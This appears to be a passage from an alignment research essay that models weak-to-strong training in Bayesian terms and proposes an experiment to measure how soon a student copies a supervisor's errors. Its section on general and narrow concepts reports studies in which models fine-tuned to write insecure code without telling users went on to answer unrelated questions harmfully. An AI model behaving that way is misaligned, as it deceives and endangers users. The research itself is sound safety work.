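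If fine-tuning on weak labels followed the same rule, imitation could come much later than in the running example. With α = 0.5 and 0.4 bits from the first label, the 100-bit advantage would last 62,500 labels instead of 250. But the student would also need many more labels to reject the other rival concepts, because evidence against them would accumulate just as slowly.

In the urn experiment, wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorised more. By itself, this suggests that larger students would copy their supervisors sooner, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues found. But the networks in the experiment had no pretraining, and a larger language model may gain more from better pretraining than it loses through a weaker preference for simplicity.

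These experiments used small networks and tasks in which only two strategies matter. Longer training also meant more sequences, so the experiments do not separate the effect of more evidence from the effect of more training steps.

### Whether gradient training samples from a posterior

One direct way to draw a network from a Bayesian posterior is to choose all its weights at random, discard it if it gets any training label wrong, and repeat until a network gets them all right. The prior probability of a function is then the share of random weight settings that produce it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite experiments in which networks found by random search generalise well, which suggests that this prior favours useful functions even without gradient descent.

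Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, compared this kind of sampling with ordinary training. They trained networks many times, recorded how often training produced each function, and estimated the probability of the same functions under random sampling of weights. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, and random sampling strongly favoured simple functions with low error. The remaining differences depended on settings such as the learning rate, batch size and training algorithm.

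This experiment supports the Bayesian reading only for a student that fits every label and therefore assumes a noise rate of zero. As shown earlier, such a student rejects the exact true concept at the first supervisor error. Weak-to-strong training often stops well before the student fits every label. The networks also started from random weights, so the experiment did not measure the prior that pretraining gives a language model.

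In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found evidence against a close match. Their approximate samples from the posterior predicted worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. Raising the posterior to a power greater than one, which concentrates it on the most probable networks, improved the predictions. In the running example, raising the whole posterior to such a power would widen the leading concept's margin but would not change which concept leads after a given number of labels.

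The learning rate can matter too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) analyses training with a constant step size. The weights eventually move around within a region near a good solution. This region grows with the step size, and at the right step size the distribution of the weights resembles a posterior. The analysis covers behaviour near a single solution, so it does not determine whether training ends near the true concept or the imitator. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate made their networks follow the Bayesian prediction more closely, but late in training it also slowed the move towards memorising.

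Early stopping weakens the analogy further, because a network stopped early has not reached any long-run distribution. In the linear example with a Gaussian prior, stopping gradient descent early gave a result similar but not identical to the posterior mean. Nobody has established a comparable match for language models fine-tuned on a few thousand labels.

Prompts can also be used to measure how fine-tuning changes a prior. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on text from one of the five sources and fitted the learning curves again. The prior of that source jumped once the fine-tuning dataset passed a certain size, and larger models needed more data before the jump. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviours, but the model still produced them when the prompt contained enough examples.

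These results support the assumption, central to the theorems about mixtures, that training mostly changes the weights of concepts a model already has. But when Arora and colleagues trained the small models on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, the models became worse at predicting text even from the preferred source. That training had altered the concepts as well as their weights.

### How few bits select a task

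If pretraining has made a concept probable, a short message should be enough to select it. Prequential coding measures the length of that message. The student predicts each label before seeing it, pays log2(1/p) bits if it gave the label probability p, and then learns from the label. For an exact Bayesian student,

extra loss compared with concept c = log2(1/P(c)) − log2(1/P(c | D))

The last term disappears once the student is certain of c, so the extra loss then equals −log₂ of c's prior probability. For example, a student might give five correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, for a total loss of 2.7 bits, and be nearly certain of the concept afterwards. If the concept predicts every label with certainty, its prior was about 15%.

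Inefficient training also adds to a real network's loss, so the extra loss can overstate the number of missing bits. The order of the labels can also change the total if the network violates the consistency conditions that Falck and colleagues tested.

The size of the smallest sufficient update provides another estimate. The safety judges that Lamb and colleagues studied needed an adjustment of only 80 bits, after earlier training for the same task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that training 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes (208 bits), brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on the school-level mathematics problems of GSM8K. An update of that size is far too small to contain the mathematics, so the model must have acquired nearly all of the ability in pretraining.

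That result required reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, possibly because worked solutions also teach the writer's style, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer is right.

An update of 208 bits does not establish a prior of 2^-208, because the researchers chose which 13 numbers to train, and another choice might need more or fewer bits. More importantly, these studies measure only how few bits a model needs to learn the task its trainers want. Estimating Δ would also require finding the smallest update that makes the same model reproduce a particular supervisor's errors.

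### General and narrow concepts that fit the same data

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow kind trained on is called emergent misalignment. The experiment compares two concepts directly, because the training data fitted both the narrow concept "write insecure code" and the general concept "behave harmfully". The models partly adopted the general one.

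In Bayesian terms, the labels here leave the odds between two concepts unchanged, so the prior determines which one the model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the general concept. They made a model learn only the narrow behaviour by adding a KL penalty that discouraged changes elsewhere. Without this penalty, the general solution was easier to reach. It achieved a lower loss for a weight change of a given size and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

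We can read the size of a weight change as a prior probability only if we know the scale of the prior. Under a Gaussian prior with variance v on each weight change, a change whose squared length is s has a log density s/(2v) nats lower than no change. If we don't know v, we can tell which of two solutions the prior favours, but not by how much. Suppose the general solution has a squared length of 1 and the narrow one 4. The prior favours the general solution by 43 bits if v is 0.05, but by only 4.3 bits if v is 0.5.

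A preference for general concepts helps weak-to-strong learning if the true concept is the general rule and the supervisor's mistakes are narrow exceptions, but harms it if the student takes the mistakes as a sign of a general trait, as in the earlier example of the careless pirate. The experiments on misalignment do not show whether a student would infer the rule or the trait from labels that are 80% correct.

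### Why the needed ratio is still missing

Applying the theory requires the ratio P(c*) / P(w) for a particular student and supervisor, which none of these experiments measures. The persona learning curves compare a persona with everything else the model might do, and the flipped-label experiments compare the truth with its reverse. The urn experiment does compare a simple concept with a longer one that fits better, but in networks without pretraining.

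Estimating the ratio from a student's answers is also hard. Suppose a student with η = 0.2 assigns all its probability to the true concept and the imitator. On a question where the two disagree, it gives the true answer a probability of 0.7994 if the true concept leads by 10 bits, and 0.7999994 if it leads by 20. In practice, a lead of 100 bits would be indistinguishable from one of 20. The lead can be measured only near the crossing, when the student is about to start copying.

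A prior measured by prompting may also differ from the prior that governs fine-tuning. A student might recognise a supervisor's style from ten examples in its prompt but take thousands of gradient steps to adopt it, or the reverse. Researchers would have to measure both priors in the same model to find out.

### An experiment that would measure it

Such an experiment needs a task for which reliable labels exist, although the student in the weak-label runs would not receive them. It could proceed as follows:

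1. Train one copy of the student on correct labels, with each question appearing once. Before each update, record how many bits the student pays to predict the next labels. Continue until the loss levels off, and add up the bits paid above that final level.
2. Do the same with another copy and the supervisor's labels for the same questions. The loss must level off here too, which for a real supervisor may take very many labels.
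3. Subtract the first total from the second. For the ideal student in the running example, the totals would be 20 and 120 bits, so the difference would be Δ = 100 bits.

Using the same questions and training procedure should cancel some effects unrelated to the prior, such as learning the answer format. Researchers could check the measurement using supervisors with artificial errors. They could reverse the label of every question that contains a negation, then reverse labels by a more complicated rule with the same error rate, and see whether the measured Δ rises.

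The next step is to use Δ to predict something new. From the reliable labels, researchers can identify the supervisor's errors and build training sets with different shares of them. For a student with a 100-bit advantage, the Bayesian calculation predicts that the imitator will draw level at these points:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels, if η stays at 0.2 | Errors among them | Labels, with best-fitting noise rates | Errors among them |
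|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 349 | 17 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 213 | 21 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 139 | 28 |

To find the actual crossing, researchers would test the student on new questions that the supervisor gets wrong and see when it starts giving the supervisor's answers. They would have to score each family of errors separately, since the student may copy the simple ones long before the rest. They would keep the number of training steps fixed, as in the test proposed earlier, and repeat each run with the labels in several orders.

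If the number of errors at the crossing stays constant, the student behaves as if it assumed a fixed noise rate. If that number rises with the share of errors, as in the last column, its assumed noise rate adapts to the labels.
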